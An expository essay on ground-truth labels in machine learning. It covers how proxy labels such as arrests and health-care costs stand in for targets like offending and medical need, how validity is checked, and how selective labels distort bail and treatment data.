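# Ground Truth as a Proxy: Choosing and Checking the Labels That Machine-Learning Systems Learn From and Are Scored Against

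## What ground truth means and where the labels come from

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of labels that a project treats as correct. A label is the value stored for one case, such as "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a scan, or "re-arrested" for someone who has left prison. Developers train a model on some of these labels and score it against others. Most labels stand in for something that nobody recorded directly, and how well they do so limits how far anyone can rely on the model or its score.

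Criminal risk assessment shows the gap. At many stages, from bail to parole, US officials consult a score for how likely a person is to commit another crime. The best-known tool is COMPAS, a commercial product that Broward County, Florida, has used. Nobody keeps a record of every crime a person commits, so the people who build and check these tools usually use rearrest as a substitute. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) measured how often known violent crimes lead to an arrest, using about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 US states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders but only 29% of rapes. Rates also varied by place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Two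 people who commit the same assault, one in each city, therefore have very different chances of entering the data as reoffenders. These arrest rates are probably too high because they leave out unreported crimes.

Police made arrests in 36% of robberies with a white offender and 19% of those with a Black offender, while the gaps for murder and rape were small. Much of the difference was geographic, because agencies that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made fewer arrests overall. For drug and traffic offences, Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. The error in using arrests to measure offending therefore changes direction with the type of crime, so no single correction factor can be used to estimate offences from arrests.

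### From the field visit to the downloaded file

The term "ground truth" comes from a setting where someone could go and look. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traced it to US military reconnaissance documents from early 1964, one of which explained it in a footnote. By 1965 it was being used in civilian remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites. *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing* (Hoffer, 1971) describes how Hoffer's team at Purdue University scanned farmland from the air, then recorded crop height and row width on the ground. The team asked the farmer or agronomist about things it could not see, such as the seed variety or planting date. For water temperature, a gap of two hours between the ground reading and the flight was critical.

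Hoffer wrote that the term "ground truth" had "fallen into disfavor", partly because the ground data were sometimes wrong, and proposed "surface observations" instead, but the new name did not catch on. Joyce's *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information*, a manual NASA published in 1978, covered collecting field data so that a computer could classify land cover in Landsat satellite images. The field visits supplied the examples for a "supervised" program, which is very close to the modern usage. By 2021, Woodhouse had counted about 22,000 articles with the term in computer science and engineering, compared with about 6,000 in remote sensing.

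Machine-learning developers adopted the term "ground truth" but mostly not the field visit it once implied. A developer who downloads a table of arrests has no site to visit, and usually nobody goes back to ask what happened in each case. Even a real visit can mislead, as Woodhouse shows with measurements of how much sunlight the Greenland ice reflects. The ground instruments measured an area of at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covered about 214,000, and the ground readings were up to 10% too high for the larger area. Woodhouse would allow the term only for simple categories that an observer can check on the spot, such as whether a field holds wheat.

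### Fitting a model to labels

Supervised learning means fitting a model to examples that already carry labels. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, introduce it through the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. It read an image of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 light sensors, multiplied each reading by a weight and added up the results. A positive sum meant one class, and any other sum meant the other. Whenever the machine's answer differed from the label, it adjusted its weights slightly, even if the label was wrong about what the image showed. Modern models are much larger, but Hardt and Recht treat the Perceptron as an early case of the method that is still the most widely used.

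Developers usually split their labelled cases in two. They fit the model on the training set and keep back the test set, so that a model which has merely memorised its examples will do badly on the new ones. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test cases on which the model's answer matches the label. In notation close to that of Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, let $x_i$ be what the developer knows about case $i$, $y_i$ its label and $h$ the model. Then, over $n$ test cases,

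$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A parole board instead wants to know whether this person will commit another crime. That is the target, $Y^*$ (measurement theorists say "construct"), and the stored label is $Y$. Developers fit the model to $Y$, but its users want $Y^*$. The target can't appear in the formula because nobody has a column of its values. A label used in place of the target is called a proxy label.

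### Where labels come from

Some labels are outcomes that a developer takes from records, such as a re-arrest or a hospital bill, which one well-known health-care algorithm used in place of medical need. Using a recorded outcome assumes that the event is recorded whenever the thing of interest happens, that this holds about equally for everyone, and that people were followed for long enough. Even a carefully defined outcome can take a lot of work to label. RisCanvi, a risk tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, counts people as reoffenders if they return to prison under a new sentence within five years of release. This is stricter than re-arrest because a court has examined the case. But courts are slow, and some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first term. Singh and Castillo had to translate the legal rules into a program, have specialists correct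 random samples of its output, and revise it until the program and the specialists agreed completely. The program then labelled 17,542 releases, 39% of them as reoffending. The agreement is good evidence that the program applies the legal definition correctly, but the labels still miss crimes that never led to a prison sentence.

Other labels record what an official or expert decided at the time, such as a court's ruling or a doctor's diagnosis. Developers who use these labels assume that the decision-maker had the relevant facts and applied the standard that the model's users care about. That assumption can fail, as it does for some uses of a standard practice dataset on mushrooms, whose labels come from an Audubon Society field guide. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, point out that species of unknown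 edibility were put in the "poisonous" class, and that the dataset no longer shows which ones they were. This rule works very well for deciding whether to eat a mushroom, but it is a problem for predicting toxicity, because the label combines species known to be poisonous with species whose edibility is unknown.

Other labels are annotations, which people assign afterwards to build a dataset. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 49,000 online workers from 167 countries checked whether pictures showed a given thing. Annotation assumes that the answer is in what annotators are shown and that they all understand the question the same way. Language models also depend on annotation, although they learn mostly from unlabelled text. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI employed 40 contractors to align a version of GPT-3 with people's preferences, and that its researchers warned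 that these contractors did not represent the model's future users.

These sources overlap. An arrest is both a recorded event and a police officer's decision, so anyone who uses arrests as labels should ask the questions that apply to each.

### Validity, noise and bias

Validity is how well a label captures the target it stands for. It depends on both the label and the target, so the same column of labels can be excellent for one purpose and poor for another. A police database with no typing errors is a good record of arrests but may be a bad record of crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes COMPAS as an unbiased measure of rearrest but a biased measure of reoffence.

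Labels can be wrong in two ways. Label noise is error that does not depend on the kind of case, as when a clerk mistypes one entry in fifty no matter whose it is. Label bias is error that differs systematically between kinds of case or groups of people, and the arrest rates of Memphis and Nashville would produce it. Woodhouse sets out a similar distinction from measurement theory, between precision, which concerns the random scatter of a measurement, and trueness, which concerns its systematic distance from the real value. Random errors tend to cancel out as the data grow, but systematic errors remain and look better supported. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) calls the racial version of this problem "target variable bias" and calculates how much of it would overturn a finding that a risk tool is fair.

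### How a set of labels becomes the standard

Although labels are this fragile, researchers mostly inherit them instead of examining them closely before each use. For *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, Jaton (2017) spent two years in a European image-processing laboratory and followed a small group working on saliency detection, the task of finding what first draws the eye in a picture. Such projects share a routine, and Jaton calls its early steps "ground-truthing". Researchers collect images, have people mark the targets by hand and store images and marks together as the ground truth. They then design the algorithm on one part of that database and evaluate it on the rest.

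Saliency was hard to label because people disagree about what draws the eye, and for years the field had no accepted reference for ordinary photographs. In 2007 Liu and colleagues narrowed the question to the single most salient object. From 130,099 photographs they picked 20,840 that they judged to contain just one. Three workers drew a rectangle on each, and the researchers kept the roughly 13,000 images on which the rectangles overlapped by at least 80%. Nine more workers then labelled 5,000 of these. By then, the researchers had removed the disagreement that made the problem hard by discarding the images that caused it. They put the dataset online, others competed on it, and researchers still framed the problem the same way when Jaton arrived in 2013.

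The group that Jaton followed wanted cluttered pictures with faces and several objects. They gathered 800 images, paid 30 online workers to mark them and spent weeks processing the marks, including a full week tracing outlines by hand. Their algorithm beat the published ones on these new labels. Reviewers rejected the paper in June 2014 because the group had not tested the algorithm on the existing ground truths, where, Jaton explains, it would have lost to algorithms designed for them. I think most researchers would say the reviewers had a point, because winning only on labels you made yourself proves little. But requiring tests on existing ground truths also favors whichever labels came first. A year later the group submitted the same labels and algorithm to a smaller conference, presenting the labels as the main contribution, and won a prize.

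The COMPAS data became a standard with even less scrutiny. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the file in 2016 to investigate the COMPAS tool, and many researchers on algorithmic fairness then adopted it. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which people had entered the file. It should have held only people whom ProPublica could follow for two years. ProPublica applied that cutoff to people who had not reoffended but not to those who had, which left 998 extra reoffenders in a file of 7,214 and raised the calculated two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

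*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) still describes the COMPAS data as 7,214 cases, though it calls the outcome rearrest. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of field as the ground truth for whether a person "re-offended", without mentioning arrest. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) concedes that the COMPAS data lack reliable ground truth but uses them anyway, to allow comparison with an earlier result. That choice is sensible for one paper, but a few hundred similar choices can keep a dataset in use as a standard. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) quotes a journal editor who was already complaining in 1992 that researchers reported accuracy on standard datasets "without regard to performance on a larger external task".

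### Why the usual test does not catch the problem

A held-back test set can detect memorisation, but it can't detect errors in the labels, because the test labels come from the same source as the training labels and share those errors. If arrests under-record assaults in Memphis, for example, they do so in both the training and test data.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 people, of whom 400 reoffend, and the police arrest 200 of those 400 and nobody else. If the labels record arrests, a model that flags only the 200 arrested people scores 100%, although it misses half of the reoffenders and is right about reoffending for only 80% of people. A model that flags all 400 reoffenders is right about reoffending for everyone but scores 80%, so a developer who relies on the test will choose the worse model.

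Something similar can happen with realistic models. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, simulated crime and arrests together so that they knew both. The more complex model predicted arrests better, but under some settings the simpler one predicted actual crime better. Information about a person's neighbourhood is the sort of input that causes this, because it helps to predict where police make arrests. A stable accuracy score is also weak evidence that the labels are sound. Barenstein's correction, which removed the 998 surplus reoffenders, changed the reoffending rate a lot but hardly changed the measured accuracy of COMPAS.

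Fairness tests have the same weakness when they compare groups using arrest data. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) used national surveys on crime victimisation and drug use to estimate how many offences the arrest data had missed. Survey answers also contain errors, but they don't come from police files, so they are about the closest this field has to a direct check on what happened.

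## Saying what is to be measured and choosing a label for it

A held-back test set can't show that the labels are wrong, so developers have to justify a label before training on it. Social scientists have long faced the same problem because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that developers should borrow social scientists' methods. For labels, this means four steps: writing the target down in words, listing the labels that could stand in for it, stating the assumption that links each label to the target, and testing that assumption.

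### Writing down the target and the assumptions

Writing down the target is worthwhile because people who use a model often don't know what it predicts. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such models, describes a typical case. A health-care team uses software that its leader calls a "risk engine". When a colleague asks which variable it predicts, the leader says it predicts risk. The developer's promotional material shows that it predicts each patient's medical costs over the next year. To find the target, the guide recommends asking which decision the software informs. This team uses it to choose patients for a programme of extra care, so the target is health needs that extra care could help with.

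A different decision calls for a different target, even in the same hospital. Nearly every US emergency department ranks arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a forecast of how many resources the patient will use. The decision is who gets a quick first look from the medical team, and missing an emergency is much worse than briefly checking someone who turns out to be fine. The *Playbook* therefore used a list of conditions that emergency doctors and nurses said they would not want to miss, translated into diagnoses and test results that the hospital already stored. Measured against that list, the index caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

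Once the target is on paper, the assumptions behind each candidate label are easier to see. For the extra-care programme, they look roughly like this:

| Candidate label | Assumption that links it to health need | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost of care next year | Equally sick people cost about the same | People who can't get care cost little, however sick they are |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | Unmet needs end in a crisis that reaches the hospital | Better care could not have prevented some of these crises |
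| Number of chronic conditions that flare up | Doctors find and record illness equally well in everyone | People who rarely see a doctor go undiagnosed |
| A test result, such as blood sugar | One measurement reflects a person's overall need | It covers one disease, and only people who took the test |

Even a simple proxy can rest on more than one assumption. A researcher might use a person's recorded income, $\hat{i}$, to measure their socioeconomic status, $s$. In Jacobs and Wallach's notation, $s=\hat{i}$ combines the claim that status is the same as income ($s=i$) with the claim that the record of income has no errors ($\hat{i}=i$). The first claim is false for an artist with a low income and a lot of wealth. The second was false in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up the wages that reached a claimant's account within a one-month window. Someone who received £1,000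 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits they needed.

### Four questions to ask of a label

Measurement theorists divide validity into several aspects. Jacobs and Wallach list seven, and four of them are especially useful for choosing a label.

A label has content validity if it covers everything the target includes and nothing else. Anyone who knows the subject can begin checking this without data. COMPAS, for example, defines recidivism as a new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony within two years. That leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and includes arrests of people who did nothing. The cost of care has a similar problem as a label for how sick people are, because it also reflects how easily they can get care.

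Convergent validity is the degree to which a label agrees with other measures of the same target. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes comparing the label with a gold standard as one common approach. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores, and one fifth-grade teacher, Sarah Wysocki, got a low rating despite excellent reviews from her principal, her colleagues and parents. A disagreement like this doesn't show which measure is wrong, but it does show which cases to investigate. Agreement can also mislead, because two risk scores that both rely on arrests will probably agree with each other, and this is almost no evidence about whether either of them measures crime.

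Predictive validity is how well a label, or a score built on it, predicts things outside the model that ought to accompany the target. If a score really measures medical need, for example, people with the same score should be about equally sick. Predictive validity is easy to confuse with test-set accuracy, which is how well a model predicts the label itself.

Consequential validity concerns what happens to people when someone acts on the label. It counts as a form of validity because people, unlike temperatures, react to being measured, and their reactions can make the measure less accurate. When school districts began to judge teachers by test scores, some teachers taught to the test, which made the scores a worse measure of teaching.

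Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and none of these questions has a fixed threshold. Two careful teams can therefore look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a label is good enough.

### Health-care cost as a label for need

The health-care algorithm that used cost in place of medical need best illustrates these checks. US health systems used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied 49,618 primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. They had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, a combination outsiders rarely see for a commercial product. Patients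 in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider enrolling them.

The algorithm did not use race as an input, and it passed a standard fairness check called calibration. For a score $R$ and an outcome $Y$, the check is whether

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}],$$

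or in words, whether people with the same score go on to have the same average outcome regardless of race. When $Y$ was cost, the two sides were close. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the following year and White patients $34,059.

When $Y$ was health, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where patients began to qualify automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier studies, the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in the risk of death.

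Both results can hold because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference averaged $1,801 a year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain it. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as to how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underrate the needs of Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately, for instance by adding inputs, would not fix this and could make it worse.

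Using a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that without the gap in health, Black patients would make up 46.5% of those who qualified automatically, instead of 17.7%. They compared a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it, swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the increase to changing the label, but it did not come from a retrained model. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict, and it only replaced White patients with Black ones.

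To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in their labels. They trained on two-thirds of the data and tested on the rest. The table shows what the highest-scoring 3% of patients accounted for under each model.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
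| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled between the first model and the last. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label, because all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well.

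The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is better evidence of what relabelling can achieve than the simulation is, but the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy label. People have to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so the count probably misses illness among those with poor access to care. The *Playbook* acknowledges this, adds that blood pressure readings have the same weakness, and recommends comparing a score with as many measures of the target as possible. In this case most of the measures led to the same conclusion, so the result probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them.

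The hospital's doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly didn't. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. If the doctors had instead picked the patients with the worst predicted health from each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

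### Whether predicting cost was a mistake

Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's original choice of label reasonable, and there is a decent argument for it. Health systems run these programmes partly to save money, and the patients who will cost the most might be the ones the programmes can help most. Insurers also record costs completely and in one unit, while health has no single agreed measure. The choice was also normal for the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

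Total cost is a doubtful label even if the only aim is to save money. A programme saves money only when it prevents an expense, and some expensive patients will need the same treatment whether or not they are enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and that they raise spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore fits the financial aim better than total cost does. In the retraining experiment, changing only the label, from total cost to avoidable cost, raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

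Even with a better measure of health, hospitals that want to enrol the people who will benefit most still assume that these are the people with the greatest needs. A care programme may be unable to help some very sick patients, while some who are less sick might gain a lot from it. Testing the assumption would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues show that cost is a poor label for need. They state the assumption that need is a good label for benefit, but don't test it.

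### What has happened since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data of 3,695,943 insured patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Because they kept the inputs and training process the same, this is strong evidence that the label had caused most of the problem. The 84% comes from a trial on stored data, though, and the 2019 paper describes wider use as a goal for a later version.

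The same group later worked with dozens of insurers, hospitals and other organisations. By 2021 it had found that mismatched labels were a far more common cause of bias than the better-known problem of training data that leave out some groups. The *Playbook* lists several examples. Clinics predict which patients will miss an appointment, but their records don't separate people who chose not to come from people who couldn't get there. Hospitals grade arthritis by what radiologists see on knee X-rays, which can miss causes of pain that patients report. These examples come from organisations that agreed to work with the group, so they can't show how common the problem is across health care.

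*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the cost algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. It followed privacy law, did not use race and predicted costs accurately, so a review of any of these would have found nothing wrong.

### How data scientists choose labels in practice

The four steps go from a target to a way of measuring it, but many data scientists work in the other direction. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen of them in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care. Most had to use data collected for another purpose. They began with a label that the data allowed, looked at the results and adjusted the label until it seemed good enough. The authors call this "bricolage", a French word for making do with what is at hand.

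Many interviewees began by reusing a definition from an earlier project. One data scientist who worked on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's average grade would exceed 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. Reusing a definition saves time and makes results comparable, but it also carries old choices into new settings. Another interviewee built software that scored school essays from one to six, and tuned it with the field's usual measure of agreement between scores. The software hardly ever gave a six, because predicting middling scores was safer. Some students rewrote the same essay 30 or more times trying to get a six.

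Others combined several outcomes to measure a target that no single column captured. To measure the "academic work ethic" of new college students, one used the gap between their school grades and the grades that their test scores would predict. Students with low values were more willing to copy homework and more likely to drop out, which is some evidence of predictive validity. But the gap could also reflect illness, a job after school or a strict teacher, and a college that acted on it as a measure of work ethic would treat those students unfairly.

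Several interviewees tested their definitions on individual cases, which is probably the most useful habit in the study. A data scientist working on animal health needed a rule for deciding from clinic records which pets had a given disease. The data scientist and a vet read the notes on animals the rule had misclassified, changed the rule and tried again, 20 to 30 times in all. They stopped when the rule covered the main features of the disease, and accepted that about 10% of the labels would be wrong. The essay-scoring team asked former teachers to explain why individual essays had received their scores. Reading cases in this way directly checks content validity, and it requires little more than time and someone who knows the subject.

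Changing the target to suit the data is riskier. One data scientist set out to predict complications of diabetes, starting with heart disease, but switched to kidney disease because it was easier to predict. However, the inputs included blood measurements closely related to the definition of kidney disease, so they may have largely contained the answer already. The data scientist told an interviewer that this was acceptable because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, and that they would have been stricter about a model for use in a clinic.

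The interviews also suggest why data scientists tend to compromise on validity rather than predictive performance. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One continued with a project only if its AUC reached 0.7, where AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Nobody had a comparable number for validity, so that standard was easier to relax. Guerdan and colleagues call this "standard erosion" and saw signs of it in several projects. One team was an exception. Its model predicted the results of patients' coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, but one member realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked sick, while the model was meant for everyone. The team gave up the project when it couldn't find a fix.

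We can't tell how common any of this is from fifteen people recruited through the researchers' own contacts, but their accounts are believable, since few people would invent a story about lowering their own standards. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that making data scientists commit to a label before they see any results would do more harm than good, because they often learn what the data can support only by working with it. They suggest that teams instead set a minimum standard for each criterion, including validity, before they start. This fits well with the four steps, as long as the written target stays the same when the label changes. It also may not require collecting new data. In the cost case, the hospital already had the records of chronic conditions that made a better label.

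### Statistical tests for comparing labels

The simplest test is a graph with the model's score on the horizontal axis, a measure of the target on the vertical axis, and a separate line for each group, which the *Playbook* recommends. If the lines separate, people from different groups with the same score have different needs. The test requires a reasonable measure of the target and enough people in each group, so researchers have looked for tests with weaker requirements.

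Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for models that may have learned to predict the wrong thing, such as an admissions model that tracks race instead of academic promise. Developers name one or more acceptable proxies for the target, such as grades or a job after graduation, and one outcome the model should not predict. The model passes only if its average error on every acceptable proxy is lower than its error on the forbidden outcome, by more than chance would explain. In Coston's admissions example, the model passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. A failure is inconclusive because the test can miss a real difference. A biased model can also pass. If developers had listed cost as an acceptable proxy for health need, a model that predicted cost well and race badly would pass, and the bias against Black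 patients would remain.

AEquity compares the candidate labels themselves. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, designed it to work on a small sample, before anyone trains a full model. It starts with the patients whom a label places at high risk and splits them by race. For each group, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each patient's data and then tries to reconstruct them, on larger and larger samples. The reconstruction error falls as the sample grows, and the shape of that curve gives an estimate of how many patients the network needs to learn what the group looks like. AEquity reports this number as a base-2 logarithm, called AEq. A more varied group needs more patients and gets a higher value. If the two groups get different values, the label has probably picked out different sorts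 of patients in each. For groups 1 and 2, developers then choose the label $k$ with the smallest gap,

$$\left|\text{AEq}_{1,k}-\text{AEq}_{2,k}\right|.$$

Gulamali and colleagues tried this on the cost case with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data. When total cost defined the high-risk group, the gap between Black and White patients was 0.47, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.52. The scale is base 2, so one group needed about 1.4 times as many patients as the other. When active chronic conditions defined the group, the interval was −0.04 to 0.16, which is consistent with no gap. The two intervals don't overlap, so the ranking of the labels is fairly secure. Among low-risk patients, the gap was significant under all three labels from the 2019 study, though it was smallest under chronic conditions.

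This is a promising result for such a small sample, but it was an easy test because everyone already knew which label was better. Gulamali and colleagues used only public data, so they presumably worked with the synthetic copy that Obermeyer and colleagues released in place of the hospital's confidential records. The method also needs a better label to be among the candidates. Gulamali and colleagues did not look for label bias in a chest X-ray dataset, because it contained no labels more reliable than the existing ones. And AEquity can show that groups differ, but not whether the cause is poor access to care or something else.

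A more basic limit is that a label can pick out similar Black and White patients without picking out the ones who need help. When Gulamali and colleagues applied AEquity to a US health survey, the gap between groups was 0.60 for death within five years and 1.00 for death within one year, so the method favoured the five-year label. A clinic that needs to know which patients may die this year can't accept that recommendation, because death within five years is a different outcome.

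## Finding out which cases were never recorded and what past decisions changed

All of these tests use cases that already have a label, but many cases have none, often because of a past decision, as with the patients whom doctors never tested for coeliac disease. A decision can also change the outcome itself, as when a treatment prevents the heart attack that a model is supposed to predict. To find out whether either has happened, developers have to work out how each label came to exist. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) provides a diagram for this.

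### How a decision comes between a case and its label

Bail is a useful example of how the diagram's five variables fit together. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that over 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores before trial. The inputs, $X$, are the information in the defendant's file, such as age and past convictions. The context, $Z$, is what the judge notices but nobody writes down, such as a relative in the courtroom offering a place to live. The decision, $D$, is whether to release the defendant. The target, $Y^*$, is whether the defendant commits a crime before trial, and the label, $Y$, is whether the police arrest them for one.

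An arrow in the diagram means that one thing affects another. Arrows run from $X$ and $Z$ to $D$ because the judge uses both. If the judge also consults a risk score, that score affects $D$ too, but it depends only on $X$. The arrows from $D$ to $Y^*$ and $Y$ cause most of the problems, because a defendant in jail can't burgle a house or be arrested for it. The direction of the arrows between the inputs and the outcome varies. For example, a long criminal record may help cause the next crime, while a disease may cause the entries in a patient's file.

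Some targets don't depend on any decision. For example, estimating the calories in a photographed meal doesn't change the meal. Only the first of the five sources of bias below can arise for such targets, whereas all five can arise when the decision affects the outcome.

| Source of bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | A company uses managers' reviews to measure job performance |
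| Intervention effects | The decision changes the outcome | Tutoring helps a pupil to pass who would otherwise have failed |
| Selective labels | An outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions | A child welfare agency's data show foster placements only for families it investigated |
| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of case, so the labels over-represent them | Courts often denied bail to some groups, and models predict re-arrest less well for those groups |
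| Confounding | Something missing from the file affected both the decision and the outcome | A doctor treats a patient because of a heart reading that nobody entered in the file |

Researchers have mostly set these problems aside. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with a model's help. In 66 of them, the experimenters assumed that the label was the target, that people and models had the same information, and that decisions had no effect on outcomes. These assumptions were harmless in some of the experiments, such as one in which people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture. But those experiments' results may not carry over to a court or a hospital, where all three assumptions usually fail.

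### A bail example

Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical files. If all were released, 10% of one half and 50% of the other would reoffend. The judge can tell the two groups apart in the courtroom and mostly releases the lower-risk one.

| Kind of defendant | Number | Would reoffend if released | Released | Reoffend after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | 500 | 10% | 450 | 45 |
| Higher risk | 500 | 50% | 50 | 25 |
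| All | 1,000 | 30% | 500 | 70 |

Of the 500 people the judge released, 70 reoffended, or 14%. A model trained on their records will assign a 14% risk to everyone with this file. If the court trusted that figure and released all 1,000 people, 300 would reoffend, or 30%. The rate among the 500 people the judge detained would have been 46%, but none of them has a label.

The data are misleading because the judge was good at the job. If the judge had tossed a coin for each defendant, about 250 of each kind would have gone free, and the recorded rate would have been the correct 30%. A larger dataset or a held-back test set would not help, because both would include only released people.

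The example also shows how selection bias differs from confounding. Suppose the file recorded what distinguished the two kinds of defendant. The judge's choices would still cause selection bias, leaving only 50 labels for the higher-risk kind, but 25 of those 50 people reoffended, so the model could learn the right rate from this small sample. If the file omits that fact, there is also confounding, and the model learns the wrong rate.

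Comparisons between groups can go wrong in the same way. Imagine two groups with this same mix of defendants, and a judge who can judge risk in the first group but not the second. The recorded rates would be 14% and 30%, although the groups are identical. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that we can compare two groups' acceptance rates without knowing any outcomes, but need the missing labels to compare their outcomes. As one remedy, it considers filling in those labels with a second model's predictions. But if that model learned only from released defendants, it would predict 14% for all of the detained ones.

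The problem can grow when a model makes the decisions and developers retrain it on the results. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which the model accepts only applicants with a certain feature, and all of them do well. The new training data then contain no counterexamples, so retraining pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed. The data can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done just as well, because their outcomes were never recorded.

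To get a first warning of these problems, developers should count everyone who came before the decision-maker, not only those with labels. Here they would find 1,000 defendants and 500 outcomes, and could ask what happened to the other 500.

### When the decision changes the outcome

Detaining a defendant prevents anyone from seeing what they would have done if released, whereas treating a patient usually changes the outcome that gets recorded. Suppose patients with a certain warning sign have a 40% chance of a heart attack without treatment and a 10% chance with it. Doctors treat 900 out of 1,000 such patients. The hospital then records 90 heart attacks among the treated and 40 among the rest, an overall rate of 13%. If patients without the sign have a 15% risk and get no treatment, a model trained on the hospital's data will rank the patients with the sign as safer. That ranking is accurate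 as long as doctors keep treating those patients as they do now. If the hospital uses the ranking to decide whom to treat, it will take treatment away from the people who need it most.

Guerdan and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that, in general, models trained in the usual way underestimate the risk of high-risk people who respond best to help. The solution is to predict what would happen under one particular decision, and the choice of decision depends on what the organisation is offering. If it offers help, such as tutoring or a care programme, it needs to know the risk without that help. For example, the developers of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports of child abuse, wanted to measure the risk before the county stepped in. If the organisation offers an opportunity, such as a loan or release on bail, it needs to know the risk if the person gets it.

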